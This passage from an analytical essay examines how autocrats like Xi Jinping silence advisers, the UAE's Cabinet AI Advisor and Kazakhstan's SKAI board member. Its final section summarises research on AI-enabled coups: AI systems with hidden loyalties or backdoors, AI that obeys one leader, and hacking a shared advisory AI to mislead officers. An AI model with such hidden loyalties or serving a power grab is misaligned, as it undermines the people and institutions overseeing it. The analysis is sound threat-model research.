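Xi took a third term as general secretary at the party congress of October 2022. Li Keqiang and Wang Yang left the Politburo before the customary retirement age, and Hu Chunhua, once a potential successor, lost his seat nine years before reaching it. All three had managed the economy at national level and had no obvious link to Xi's earlier career. Xi consulted only 30 people about the new line-up, and none of them were party elders. Retired leaders could no longer object through a body like the Deng-era Central Advisory Commission, and the best known of them were over eighty.

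Wu's *Changes of Factional Dynamics under Xi Jinping* traces the shift through the Politburo's membership. Of the 25 people who joined it in 2012, Wu links nine to Hu or the Communist Youth League and eight to Jiang, and identifies nobody who was clearly Xi's protégé. By 2017 at least twelve members were Xi's followers. In 2022 almost no leaders remained who had their own followers and no close connection to Xi. These labels are uncertain because everyone has to profess loyalty to the leader in office, but the change is too large for mislabelling to explain.

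Factions survived in a different form. Li Qiang, who became premier in 2023, and Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, have followers, but both owe their positions to Xi. Wu argues that such groups gather evidence of corruption against one another and take it to Xi. He has little reason to protect an accused official whom he knows only through Li or Cai, as long as he controls Li and Cai. In Argentina, factional rivalry had made it risky for a commander to dismiss an officer from the Legislative Advisory Commission, because the officer's friends could retaliate. Xi's subordinates could not retaliate against him, so their rivalry led them to inform on one another instead.

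Wu also expects less debate about policy under this arrangement. In Xi's early years, Li Keqiang still promoted his own economic programme, which favoured private business and less government investment. He was also associated with an index of rail freight, electricity use and bank lending that could be used to check doubtful official statistics. He could not change Xi's overall course, but people knew he preferred a different one. Wu finds no significant initiative by Li Qiang that departs from Xi's framework.

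### Purges of Xi's own appointees

With no rivals of any weight left in the leadership, one might have expected fewer purges. Wu's figures show the opposite.

| Leadership chosen in | Central Committee members and alternates punished or under investigation after three and a half years | Politburo members purged |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 5.32% | 1 of 25, over the whole term |
| 2017 | 0.8% | None |
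| 2022 | 12.5% | 3 of 24, by April 2026 |

The three Politburo members were He Weidong, Zhang Youxia and Ma Xingrui. General He, second vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, vanished from public view in March 2025. The party expelled him that October, together with Admiral Miao Hua, who had run the army's political department. On 24 January 2026 the Defence Ministry announced an investigation of General Zhang, the commission's first vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department. In April investigators announced a case against Ma, a former party chief of Xinjiang.

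The charges against Zhang changed. The day after the announcement, according to Johnson, the army's newspaper accused him and Liu mainly of a political offence, trampling on the chairman responsibility system. When the Politburo expelled both men in September, Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) gave more space to bribery, though it also mentioned disloyalty and "self-serving cliques".

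Outside observers have to guess at the real reasons. Nye (2026) suggests in *Why Xi Jinping Is Purging China's Top Leaders* that Xi first allowed He and Miao to go after Zhang's network, then dropped them when Zhang reportedly produced evidence against them. Wu gives a similar account and adds that once they had gone, no other general could balance Zhang, which made him dangerous to Xi. Johnson puts less weight on rivalry and thinks Zhang's long career and combat experience gave him an authority in the army that did not come from Xi and had partly survived the reorganization. The two accounts are compatible, and under either, Zhang's independent standing put him at risk. An officer who wanted protection for telling Xi something unwelcome would have needed a patron with that kind of standing.

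The Central Committee met from 26 to 29 October 2026. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) records that 162 full members and 117 alternates attended. The party had elected 205 full members in 2022, so at least 43 of them were absent. The number is probably higher, because the party fills vacancies from the alternates and promoted ten more at this meeting. NPR's *Key takeaways from this week's political meeting in Beijing* (2026) reports that many of the absentees are believed to be under investigation.

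According to NPR and the Chinese text of the communiqué, the meeting confirmed 33 expulsions, including those of Zhang, Liu and Ma. Sixteen of the cases came from the military commission. Hürriyet Daily News' *China ruling party says 'eliminated dangers' after 33 expelled* (2026) calls the total a record. The Central Military Commission, which had seven members in 2022, now consists of Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, who built his career there on discipline and corruption cases. An Associated Press dispatch, ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026), confirms this and reports that the meeting also gave Zhang Shengmin a Politburo seat. In August, many senior posts below the commission appeared to have only acting or unconfirmed holders, according to CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild*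 (2026).

Formally, the Central Committee elects the general secretary, and its Soviet counterpart twice decided whether Khrushchev stayed in power. Shirk compares the Chinese committee's members to the cardinals who elect a pope, except that cardinals keep their votes until they are 80, while Central Committee members depend on the top leaders for their jobs. In October 2026 the committee's role was to confirm the 33 expulsions that the Politburo had already decided on.

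### The prediction that the elite would restrain Xi

In June 2025 the Politburo reviewed new rules on the party's decision-making and coordinating bodies, among them the committees through which Xi had gathered power. Burton argued in *New evidence indicates China's Communist Party is reigning in strongman Xi* that these rules formally reduced Xi's control over policy. Burton also pointed to meetings chaired by Li Qiang, Xi's recent praise of shared leadership, and state media reusing old footage of Xi and dropping some of his titles. Burton thought Xi might be moving towards a more ceremonial role, perhaps under pressure from military factions that resented the purges.

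If that had been right, Xi would have found it harder to remove generals and control appointments. Instead, within sixteen months he had removed both vice-chairmen of the military commission, including the man many commentators had considered his most likely challenger. The October 2026 communiqué still called Xi the core of the Central Committee and credited the leadership under him with a new body of doctrine, "Xi Jinping Thought on Party Building".

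Burton's reading was plausible given the evidence available in the summer of 2025. Miao and He were both seen as Xi's men, so their disappearance could have meant that he was losing to someone else. Zhang's fall made this much harder to sustain. Ajirotutu and colleagues, writing in the same month as Burton, were closer to the truth. They found that Xi was still as prominent in state media as before and still chaired Politburo meetings, and they judged that he remained dominant. But they also described him as heavily reliant on Zhang and acknowledged that a challenge might already have arisen and failed.

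The new rules were ambiguous from the start, because delegation and a loss of power can look alike on paper. A leader in his seventies who wants to travel less and attend fewer meetings also needs rules about who decides what in his absence. If he is only delegating, he can still take decisions back, and nothing published in June 2025 specified who could stop him from doing so. The October 2026 communiqué is similarly ambiguous. It calls for better rules on how the "number one" leaders of party bodies use their power, but also for stronger centralised leadership by the party's top organs, so the limits seem intended for Xi's subordinates.

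### What happened to advice

In October 2015 the party revised its disciplinary code to forbid "improper discussion" of the central leadership's major policies. Members who questioned those policies in public could face anything from a warning to expulsion. In principle they could still object through internal channels, but the code did not define "improper", so a cautious official had reason to say less than the rules allowed. Shirk adds that the discipline commission began to pursue local officials who failed to carry out economic and environmental policies. An official who reported that a policy was not working might therefore be disciplined for failing to carry it out.

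China's zero-COVID policy of lockdowns and mass testing had kept deaths very low in 2020, but the Omicron variant spread much more easily than earlier variants. In April 2022 Zhong Nanshan, the country's best-known respiratory doctor, wrote with a colleague in the English-language *National Science Review* that China could not pursue zero-COVID in the long run. Censors removed a Chinese version of the article. On 5 May the Standing Committee told officials to fight any words or acts that distorted, doubted or denied the policy.

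Later that month, Li Keqiang told a very large video conference of officials that the economy was in some respects doing worse than in 2020. He did not ask for the policy to end. It lasted until December, when, following protests in several cities, the government dropped most restrictions within days. Winter was starting, and only about 40 percent of people over 80 had received a booster.

Xi almost certainly knew the case against zero-COVID, since he had personally given Zhong the country's highest medal in 2020. Zhong gave his advice and the leadership overrode him, as Soviet leaders had overridden Marshal Ogarkov's warnings about Afghanistan. The ban on doubting the policy probably did more to harm preparations for reopening than to keep Xi uninformed, because officials could not easily plan for the end of a policy they were forbidden to question. The cost of testing and the speed at which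 the virus was already spreading also hampered the preparations. The Standing Committee that issued the May order still included Li Keqiang and Wang Yang, so leaders without close ties to Xi had formally backed silencing his critics.

Economists got into trouble for milder criticism. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that the authorities had detained Zhu Hengpeng, deputy director of the Institute of Economics at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, after he criticised Xi's handling of the economy in a private chat group. One of Zhao Ziyang's groups of young reformers had worked at the same institute. In December 2024 Gao Shanwen, chief economist at a state-owned brokerage, told an audience in Washington that nobody knew China's true growth rate. He guessed that it had been about 2 percent a year over the previous two or three years, when the official figure was close to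 5. The Journal reported that Xi was angry and that the authorities barred Gao from speaking in public.

Zhu's remarks were private, which suggests that the limits on discussion reached well beyond public statements. In the late 1990s Zhu Rongji had only rebuked economists who opposed him on grain policy. Gao's case is also relevant to the bargain that Boix and Svolik describe, in which allies need to know how much money the regime really has. No senior leader is known to have defended either economist, although other leaders would also benefit from reliable growth figures. This looks like another case of free riding, and by 2024 a leader who spoke up risked more than before. Two cases that reached the foreign press can't show how most Chinese economists are treated, and neither man was one of Xi's personal advisers.

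Fear also affects people whose job is to act rather than advise. After the October 2026 meeting, Neil Thomas of the Asia Society Policy Institute told NPR that closer inspection may lead local officials to avoid risks and experiment less, the opposite of what Xi wants. *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* (Loo, 2026) reports a similar warning from analysts. With fewer experiments, the central government would lose a kind of advice that mattered a great deal in the case of household farming.

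### Why the old restraints failed

Shirk offers six reasons why the rules of the Deng era did not hold. No written rule told a general secretary when to retire. Former leaders kept interfering, but by 2018 Jiang was 91 and Hu stayed out of Xi's way. After the Tiananmen crisis of 1989, the party gave one person the top posts in party, state and army, whereas Vietnam's Communists divide them. No court or legislature could enforce the rules against the party's leaders. The Central Committee was supposed to supervise the leaders who controlled its members' careers. Finally, collective leadership had performed badly under Hu, with poor coordination between ministries and unchecked corruption.

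The absence of a written rule seems the least important of Shirk's reasons. The presidential term limit was written down, and the legislature removed it with two votes against. A written limit for the general secretary might have made the breach more conspicuous, but someone would still have had to object. Most of her other reasons describe conditions that Hu also inherited, and Hu did not become a strongman. They explain why an ambitious leader could succeed, but not why it happened when it did. The record of the Hu years, the decline of the elders and Xi's own ambition better explain the timing.

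Several experts told the South China Morning Post that much of the elite agreed to concentrate power because they blamed divided authority for corruption, factionalism and drift. Under that division, according to Shirk, each ministry had a patron on the Standing Committee, and the members approved one another's projects because they feared causing a split. When Bo Xilai campaigned openly for promotion, nobody stopped him until his police chief fled to an American consulate in 2012 with information linking Bo's wife to a murder.

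The evidence of an agreement is indirect and comes from the arrangements of 2012, complaints made at the time, and Xi's own later account, which is not neutral. Even if the agreement existed, its terms probably did not include rule without a time limit. People who want a chairman strong enough to discipline corrupt generals may not want one who can also imprison the people who backed him. Gueorguiev, who argues that the elite had asked for a strongman, accepts that Xi went further than they may have expected. Consent explains 2012 well but not 2018, because by then the people who might have withdrawn it had lost much of their ability to act. In terms of Boix and Svolik's model, the allies may have willingly increased the ruler's power and then found that he no longer needed to share it.

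Shirk expected that elite resistance might reach critical mass in Xi's second term, because he was taking away other politicians' patronage and hopes of promotion. No such resistance became visible. Officials may well have resented Xi as much as she supposed, but resentment gave them no way to organise.

Gueorguiev mainly argues that Xi's gain in power did not necessarily weaken the party. He takes this from Dan Slater's work on Malaysia, where Prime Minister Mahathir Mohamad dominated his party without destroying it. On this view, institutions in an autocracy exist mainly to carry out the regime's will and defeat its opponents, and only secondarily to restrain the leader. A party that fell apart in 2012 would have been useless, and Xi restored its discipline and extended its reach into the ministries, the courts and private business.

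This was a reasonable judgement in 2018, but later events have weakened it, partly for reasons that Gueorguiev foresaw. He noticed that only 32 of the 204 full Central Committee members chosen in 2017 had been born after 1960 and could serve two more terms, compared with 70 a decade earlier. He also identified six younger members who were rising quickly, probably thanks to Xi. By October 2026 the party had expelled two of the six, Liu Zhenli and the former industry minister Jin Zhuanglong. The party may still be very good at enforcing Xi's orders, but making him secure has done it some harm, since it cannot keep its military commission or its Central Committee full.

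An effective party apparatus can endanger advisers when it has no power over the leader. Gueorguiev predicted that concentrated power would silence critics and lead to avoidable mistakes, and the way China carried out zero-COVID in 2022 fits that prediction well.

Observers widely expect Xi to take a fourth term at the congress due in the second half of 2027. Wu thinks that as Xi ages, the groups beneath him will compete more openly over the succession, as factions did in Mao's last years, and that this could eventually produce a new oligarchy. Economists and officers with unwelcome views might then find patrons again. Until Xi's hold weakens, though, another leader who gathers experts around him risks appearing to build the kind of independent following that Xi has been removing.

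## AI advisers in the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan

The United Arab Emirates is a better place than today's China to look for people who could protect an adviser. It is a federation of seven monarchies, and the other rulers do not owe their thrones to the federal president, whereas Xi Jinping's colleagues owe their posts to him. The UAE government has also gone unusually far in bringing AI into its cabinet's work.

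### The Cabinet AI Advisor

On 20 June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the federal Cabinet in January 2026. It would also join the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal entities and government companies. He wanted it to analyse these bodies' decisions immediately and give them technical advice, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025). Middle East AI News, a trade newsletter, reported that the announcement followed a successful trial in Cabinet meetings.

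On 2 September 2026 the UAE Cabinet launched the Cabinet AI Advisor. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* (2026) describes 32 specialised AI advisers that assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of policies, laws and programmes put before ministers. They also compare each proposal with practice abroad, relate it to national priorities and make recommendations drawn from "an approved set of inputs and sources". The system also connects each proposal to relevant past decisions, as The National reported, and tracks whether officials carry out what the Cabinet decides.

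A system like this could be useful even if nobody tried to hide anything. Yasser Al Shehhi, an AI specialist in a national programme for Emirati experts, told the newspaper Al Bayan that a transport policy can affect the economy, the environment and infrastructure, and that AI could help connect these effects. A minister who sees only transport figures might miss the effects in other areas.

The government did not explain in September whether the Advisor is the system announced in 2025, a successor or something separate. It also did not call the Advisor a Cabinet member, and it has given neither system a vote.

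It is also unclear how far the Advisor can contradict the people it serves. It assesses proposals against national priorities, which the country's leaders set. Its assessment could presumably show that a new airport would do little for a priority such as tourism, but the government has not said whether the Advisor could identify the priority as a mistake.

At the same meeting the Cabinet approved a second system, supported by the Advisor, for issuing Cabinet decisions "within a governed framework". This system may only speed up the drafting and circulation of documents, or it may let some decisions go out with little discussion. The experts told Al Bayan that the Advisor would not replace human decision-makers. They belong to an official programme, so their support is weak evidence. One of them, Sultan Al Raisi, added, though, that AI's growing role in policy needs clear rules on transparency,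 verification and accountability.

### How seven rulers share power

The Federal Supreme Council, the highest federal authority, consists of the rulers of Abu Dhabi, Dubai, Sharjah, Ajman, Umm Al-Quwain, Fujairah and Ras Al-Khaimah. They elect the federal president and vice-president from among themselves for five-year terms. Simmons, writing for the Forum of Federations, stresses that the rulers derive their legitimacy from their own emirates and not from the council. In this respect they resemble the Argentine officers whose factions had their own resources and careers.

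Each ruler has one vote. According to the business publication MEED, procedural matters need a simple majority, while substantive ones need five votes, including those of Abu Dhabi and Dubai. Either of these two emirates can therefore block a substantive measure alone, and any three of the other five can block it together. Only 16 of the 128 possible combinations of votes are enough to pass such a measure.

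Abu Dhabi is more powerful than Dubai, although the formal rule treats them as equals. It has most of the country's oil and lent Dubai billions of dollars during Dubai's debt crisis in 2009. By custom, Abu Dhabi's ruler becomes president and Dubai's becomes prime minister. The smaller emirates depend heavily on federal money, so it must be risky for three of them to vote against Abu Dhabi.

The two leading families also share the Cabinet's most important posts. The official account of the September meeting names Sheikh Mohammed and two of his sons, who head the defence and finance ministries. It also names Mansour bin Zayed, who runs the Presidential Court, and Saif bin Zayed, the interior minister. Both are sons of the UAE's founding president, Sheikh Zayed, and brothers of the current president, Mohamed bin Zayed. If all of these men receive the Advisor's reports, neither Abu Dhabi nor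 Dubai could easily hide an embarrassing finding from the other.

But a veto protects an adviser only if acting against the adviser requires a vote. The government has not said that removing a source from the Advisor's approved set needs the consent of the Supreme Council, or even of the Cabinet. An official may be able to remove one as routine maintenance, which would leave the other rulers with no decision to block. Similarly, Li Keqiang could not point to a broken rule when Xi's new committees took over the cabinet's work.

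### Who runs the AI bodies

Before launching the Advisor, Sheikh Mohammed renamed the Ministerial Development Council the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, with Mansour bin Zayed as chairman. The council reviews policies, laws and strategies from federal bodies and makes recommendations to the Cabinet. It also supervises projects that expand the federal government's use of AI, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* (2026). The government wants half of its sectors, services and operations to use *agentic* AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy, within two years.

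In June 2026 Sheikh Mohammed approved an Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority under Omar Al Olama, whom the UAE had made the world's first minister for AI in 2017. The authority combines three older offices and reports directly to the Cabinet. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority* (2026) lists its duties as managing government data, running data platforms that support decisions, and setting standards for AI. These powers would make it a natural choice to oversee the Advisor, but the announcement predates the Advisor's launch and does not mention such a system.

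The Advisor serves both the Cabinet and Mansour's council. Two bodies that examine a proposal in turn can normally catch each other's mistakes. If both rely on the same AI system and sources, the second review may repeat the errors of the first. Argentina's Legislative Advisory Commission partly avoided this problem because officers from three rival services studied each bill.

Having 32 advisers does not solve the problem either. If ten independent experts each have a 50 percent chance of noticing that a dam's cost estimate is too low, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in a thousand. But if ten AI advisers share a set of sources from which someone has removed the only study showing the higher costs, all ten will probably miss it. A minister who consulted several of them might take their agreement as confirmation.

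### What the UAE has not published

An approved set of sources can keep out forged documents, advertising and text that outsiders have planted to mislead an AI system. But whoever controls the set can also change the advice without altering the AI model.

| Question | What the government has announced | What it has not announced |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the sources? | Recommendations come from an approved set | Who approves it, what it contains, and who can see it |
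| Who can change the system? | Mansour's council supervises federal AI projects, and Al Olama's authority sets AI standards | Who writes the Advisor's instructions, chooses its models or can alter either |
| Who sees its reports? | It supports ministers in the Cabinet and the ministerial council | Whether all ministers receive the same report, and whether the seven rulers do |
| Who may audit it? | It must meet national cybersecurity standards and keep Cabinet business confidential | Whether anyone checks its advice for accuracy or interference |

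Some of these rules may exist in internal documents. Most governments keep cabinet papers secret, and the UAE would have good reason not to publish every source its ministers use. But it could still privately give every ruler a copy of the approved sources and a record of each change to them. Without something like this, a ruler who suspected interference would have to ask the people running the system whether they had interfered.

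Cybersecurity standards are a poor substitute for an audit of the advice. They can stop an intruder from changing the Advisor's instructions, but not an official who has permission to change them. The AI and Data Authority could not easily audit the advice independently either, because it reports to the Cabinet, which uses the advice.

The government has not said who built the Advisor's models. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, November 2026) reported that 17 partners had joined the wider programme to bring AI into federal operations. No published evidence connects these partners to the Advisor, but if one of them supplied it, people outside the UAE's elite might be able to change it too.

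The Advisor was three months old in early December 2026. There is no public record of it contradicting a minister, or of anyone altering it afterwards. An elite needs four things to protect an adviser. The UAE's rulers clearly have one of them, some power to act, and may have another, the ability to survive the consequences. It is much less clear whether they could detect tampering.

### Kazakhstan's digital board member

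Kazakhstan put an AI system on the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the sovereign wealth fund that holds the state's shares in the national railway and in major energy and uranium companies. The fund presented the system, called SKAI, to President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev on 2 October 2025. *First in the Region* (Samruk-Kazyna, 2025) described SKAI as an independent board member with voting rights. *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai, 2025) reported that SKAI would be able to vote on matters including strategy and finance.

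A director normally counts as independent if he has no close ties to the company's managers or owner. SKAI depends almost entirely on such ties, since the fund trained it on board documents going back to 2008 and it runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's own companies. The fund is also extending SKAI into a wider system that collects production and financial data from its companies and will help staff with purchasing, investment and legal work (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, *Kazakhstan Actively Introduces AI Solutions into Production Processes*, 2026). If SKAI relies on this data when it advises the board, managers could hide a failure by changing what their companies enter.

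SKAI's legal status is uncertain. When they announced SKAI, neither the fund nor the prime minister's office cited a law allowing software to serve as a director, and many countries allow only humans to be directors. The government, as the fund's sole shareholder, elects the human directors by formal decision. KASE's *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025), a stock exchange notice, gives the date of one such decision and states that the board has seven people. The fund's announcement of SKAI described a presentation to the president but no election.

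By August 2026, Samruk-Kazyna's web page *Board of Directors* listed SKAI alongside seven humans. It labelled four of the humans "Independent Director" but SKAI only a "Member". KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) had counted eight "people" on the board in May, so the exchange seems to have counted SKAI as a person, unless a human director left between May and August. These sources do not establish whether a court would uphold a decision that depended on SKAI's vote.

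If the vote does count, who controls SKAI could matter a great deal. The prime minister, Olzhas Bektenov, chairs the board. With seven directors, he needs three others to vote with him to win. If SKAI became an eighth director and always voted with him, he would need only two humans, provided he has a casting vote in a tie, as many chairmen do. An official who could rewrite SKAI's instructions would in effect hold a seat on the board. Bektenov may not need SKAI's vote, since the government chooses the directors.

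SKAI took part in its first board meeting late in 2025. *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025) describes reports, questions and instructions, but no vote by SKAI or anyone else. Bektenov stressed the importance of supporting domestic producers. SKAI then supplied figures showing that the fund's purchases from these producers had risen by 75 percent, from 411 billion tenge in the first nine months of 2024 to 721 billion in the same period of 2025.

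The percentage is correct, but other figures in the official account raise doubts. The number of producers fell from 516 to 497, so the extra money did not reach more firms. The account lists 414 contracts for the 516 producers in 2024, but 7,227 contracts in 2025. One contract can cover several firms, but a misprint or a change in how officials counted seems more likely. The account does not record anyone at the meeting asking about the difference, though listeners need to check the figures even of an AI adviser that nobody has tampered with.

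No vote by SKAI has become public since then, nor has any case in which it opposed the fund's managers. Nurlan Zhakupov, the fund's chief executive, had called SKAI's arrival on the board a "quantum leap". On 12 November 2026 Kazakhstan's security service announced that it had detained him and the head of the national railway on suspicion of corruption, Radio Azattyq reported. The service also detained executives of the uranium company Kazatomprom. According to Kutubaeva, a journalist at Forbes Kazakhstan, some analysts saw mainly a problem of reputation, while others pointed to deeper faults in how the fund was run.

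The fund had promised that SKAI would make management more transparent. The public evidence gives no reason to think that SKAI protected the fund, but it can't show that SKAI missed something it should have seen. The accusations are unproven, and any wrongdoing may have left no trace in the documents SKAI could read. SKAI may also have raised concerns that the board kept private.

On 1 December Tokayev met the fund's new head, Zhenis Kasymbek. Aq Zhaiyq, a newspaper in western Kazakhstan, reported in *Работу руководства «Самрук-Қазына» проверят до 31 марта 2027 года по поручению Токаева* (2026) that the president accused the fund of overstaffing, protectionism and imitating reform. It also reported that he ordered a review of its managers' performance by 31 March 2027 and said that AI must not become a toy. He was speaking about AI in industry and agriculture and did not name SKAI in the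 remarks the newspaper printed. Kasymbek has replaced Zhakupov, who had welcomed SKAI to the board, so what happens to SKAI's seat now may show how secure it was.

### AI advice to China's leaders

No AI system is publicly known to advise Xi Jinping or the Politburo Standing Committee. The closest evidence is a 2018 South China Morning Post report that the Foreign Ministry was using an early AI system from the Chinese Academy of Sciences to help assess the risks of investments abroad. The Politburo also held study sessions on AI in 2018 and 2025, in which human experts briefed the leaders on the technology. The party keeps its leaders' briefings secret, so they could be receiving advice from AI without the public knowing. Officials may also use chatbots to draft papers that reach Xi, so AI could influence what he reads without his knowledge.

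## Whether AI frees rulers from their allies

Allies can protect an adviser only while the ruler needs them. Khrushchev needed Marshal Zhukov because he had aircraft, and Argentina's commanders needed their factions because they had troops. If AI systems did enough of what generals, ministers and police chiefs now do, a ruler could treat his advisers as he liked, whatever his allies thought.

### Machines in place of supporters

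*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, sets out this argument in detail. Forethought is concerned about presidents and company executives as well as autocrats, but it starts from the fact that even dictators rely on other people to stay in power. It describes three developments that could end this dependence: AI systems that obey one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable AI.

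Obedient AI systems would replace soldiers, police and officials. A ruler has to earn and keep the loyalty of human staff, some of whom will refuse to fire on a crowd or will leak an order they think illegal. Developers could instead train an AI workforce to follow one person's orders. Forethought doesn't expect this to happen by default, because many people will want government systems to obey the law. But a head of state often formally commands the armed forces, which gives him a respectable reason to demand obedience. Designers might also train a system to follow both the law and the head of state without deciding which comes first, and a war scare may leave no time to decide. The ruler would not need to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the others from intervening.

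*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains how automation weakens two restraints on a government. Soldiers and police can overthrow it, or stand aside while its opponents do, and they can refuse particular orders.

An AI system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve an institution while working for someone else. It would replace the accomplices a plotter now has to recruit inside an army or a ministry, any of whom might talk. Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI company would be best placed to arrange this, because once AI systems did the company's research, no employee would have to know. An autocrat's allies might discover too late that the system running the army's communications obeyed only him, or he might discover too late that it obeyed whoever built it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) forecasts robot police and armies that are completely loyal to a dictator.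 It also warns that such forces could make coups more likely, since a rival might take them over through a backdoor or a cyberattack.

An AI system that only the ruler could use would replace his strategists, weapons designers and hackers. Today, a ruler who wants to remove a powerful general has to confide in somebody. If the system planned better than any human expert, he could keep the plan to himself. He could also ask it how to get obedient AI systems into the army, and whether the ones already there were loyal enough.

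In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of a country's officers rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. Plotters hack it to tell them all that a coup already has broad support, so nobody resists. A ruler could use the same trick to convince each of his allies that the others would stay loyal to him.

Forethought's remedies include buying military AI from several independent suppliers and making sure that no one person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. Forethought hopes that other powerful people would resist a leader who tried to remove these safeguards. It wrote the remedies with democracies in mind. In an autocracy, they would depend on the ruler's allies to defend them, and AI would already be weakening those allies' position.

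### The effect on the balance of power

Boix and Svolik's model does not include AI, but extending the earlier numerical example shows how much AI a ruler would need to remove the allies' threat of rebellion.

In the example, the ruler and his allies together hold 0.8, of which the ruler's own power is $\lambda$. If AI takes over a share $a$ of what the allies do, his power rises to

$$\lambda + a(0.8-\lambda).$$

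With a council that can check his claims, he keeps his promises only while his power is below about 0.63.

AI can also make it harder for allies to act together. Nagawa (2026) observes in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that civil servants can resist abuses because politicians cannot fully see what they think or do. AI tools can now merge records from once-separate systems, which lets leaders find and punish officials they consider disloyal. Ministers and generals leave similar records, so leaders could use these tools against them too.

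Suppose that surveillance catches a would-be deserter in advance with probability $s$, and that he then suffers the penalty $r$ whatever happens to the rebellion. An undecided ally breaks even when

$$(1-s)\left[(1-x)b - xr\right] = sr,$$

where $x$ is the fraction of allies who must desert for the rebellion to succeed, and $b$ is the challenger's offer. With $b=r$, as before, this gives

$$x=\frac{1-2s}{2(1-s)}.$$

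Without surveillance, allies will join a rebellion if it needs no more than half of them. If $s$ is 0.2, the limit falls to 37.5 percent, and if $s$ is 0.5 or more, none of them will join. The table shows how large either change must be to make a ruler with a council stop sharing.

| Ruler's own power $\lambda$ | Share of the allies' work that AI must take over | Or: chance of catching a deserter in advance |
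|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 57% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 14% | 12.5% |

The stronger a ruler already is, the less AI he needs to free himself from his allies. Changes that are too small to free him separately can also do so together. At $\lambda=0.5$, for example, he stops sharing if AI does a fifth of his allies' work and catches a quarter of deserters. The surveillance figures are probably too high, because they don't include the support a rebellion loses when the ruler arrests some of its members.

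Allies might preserve the bargain by asking for less. At $\lambda=0.7$ the ruler will break a promise to share half of his income but keep a promise to share 45 percent. AI could therefore reduce what allies receive long before it makes them worthless to him. This would not help an adviser much, since a minister who has to give something up will probably stop protecting an outspoken economist before he accepts less income.

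The allies can also use AI. The political scientist Steven Feldstein argues in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) that AI gives autocrats scale, speed and efficiency but also makes corruption harder to hide. A minister might use it to compare the ruler's account of oil revenue with customs and shipping records. In the model, better information of this kind has the same effect as a council, so it helps only against a ruler of moderate strength.

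### Watching and enforcing

Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, objects that "seeing is not enforcing". AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance, but they still rely on people to carry out coercion, such as arresting a protester whom a camera has identified, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey.

The same is true of struggles at the top. In 1953 Lavrentiy Beria ran the Soviet security police and presumably had files on all his colleagues, but the files did not stop them from persuading army officers to arrest him.

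Iran offers more recent evidence. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI-driven street cameras to find women who broke the dress code. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian 2026) reports that women kept defying the code and that the cameras did not stop millions of people from joining the uprising of January 2026. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, so it still needed people who were willing to shoot. The death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand.

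Anastasopoulos and Lian also doubt that AI can identify opponents as accurately as rulers hope. Any system that labels people as risky must set a threshold, and lowering it to catch more opponents also flags more innocent people. Suppose a system is 99 percent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 others. Human reviewers can sort through the alerts, but that brings back the delays and staff that the system was supposed to eliminate. A better model does not solve this, because dissidents are rare and people change their behaviour once they know what gets flagged. Officials also corrupt the data. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the COVID health codes of angry bank depositors red to stop them from travelling to a protest.

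False accusations are a much smaller problem for a ruler who monitors his own elite. Suppose five of the 205 full members of China's Central Committee are plotting. A system that is 99 percent accurate will probably catch all five and wrongly accuse two others, and investigators can easily question seven people. Such accuracy is unlikely, though, because there are few past conspiracies to learn from and senior politicians are practised at hiding what they think. At 80 percent accuracy, the system would catch four plotters and accuse 40 loyal members. If the ruler purged all 44, the remaining members would have good reason to plot against him.

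Lian's argument is strongest against the idea that AI can already replace human enforcers. It gives less reason to think advisers are protected, because the people who enforce a ruler's orders are often not the people who could restrain him. A squad of policemen can shirk, but it can't demand that he leave the statistics office alone. To arrest a general, he needs only one reliable squad, and surveillance may help him find it. The foreign militias in Iran also show that a regime can recruit some of its enforcers abroad. A ruler could therefore still need thousands of armed men without depending on any particular general or minister.

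### The people who run the systems

A ruler needs engineers to build, maintain and retrain his AI systems, and they could become allies he can't do without. The political scientist Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, summarises an article he wrote with the security expert Bruce Schneier, in which they call such engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Rome's emperors and sometimes replaced them.

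The engineers have power over the ruler because they decide which threats a system reports to him and how it presents them, and he lacks the technical knowledge to check their work. When the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched on Moscow in 2023, Vladimir Putin depended on his security services to tell him what was happening. In Gunitsky and Schneier's scenario, a future ruler gets such warnings from software, and engineers who have made a deal with his challenger delay the alerts by a few hours.

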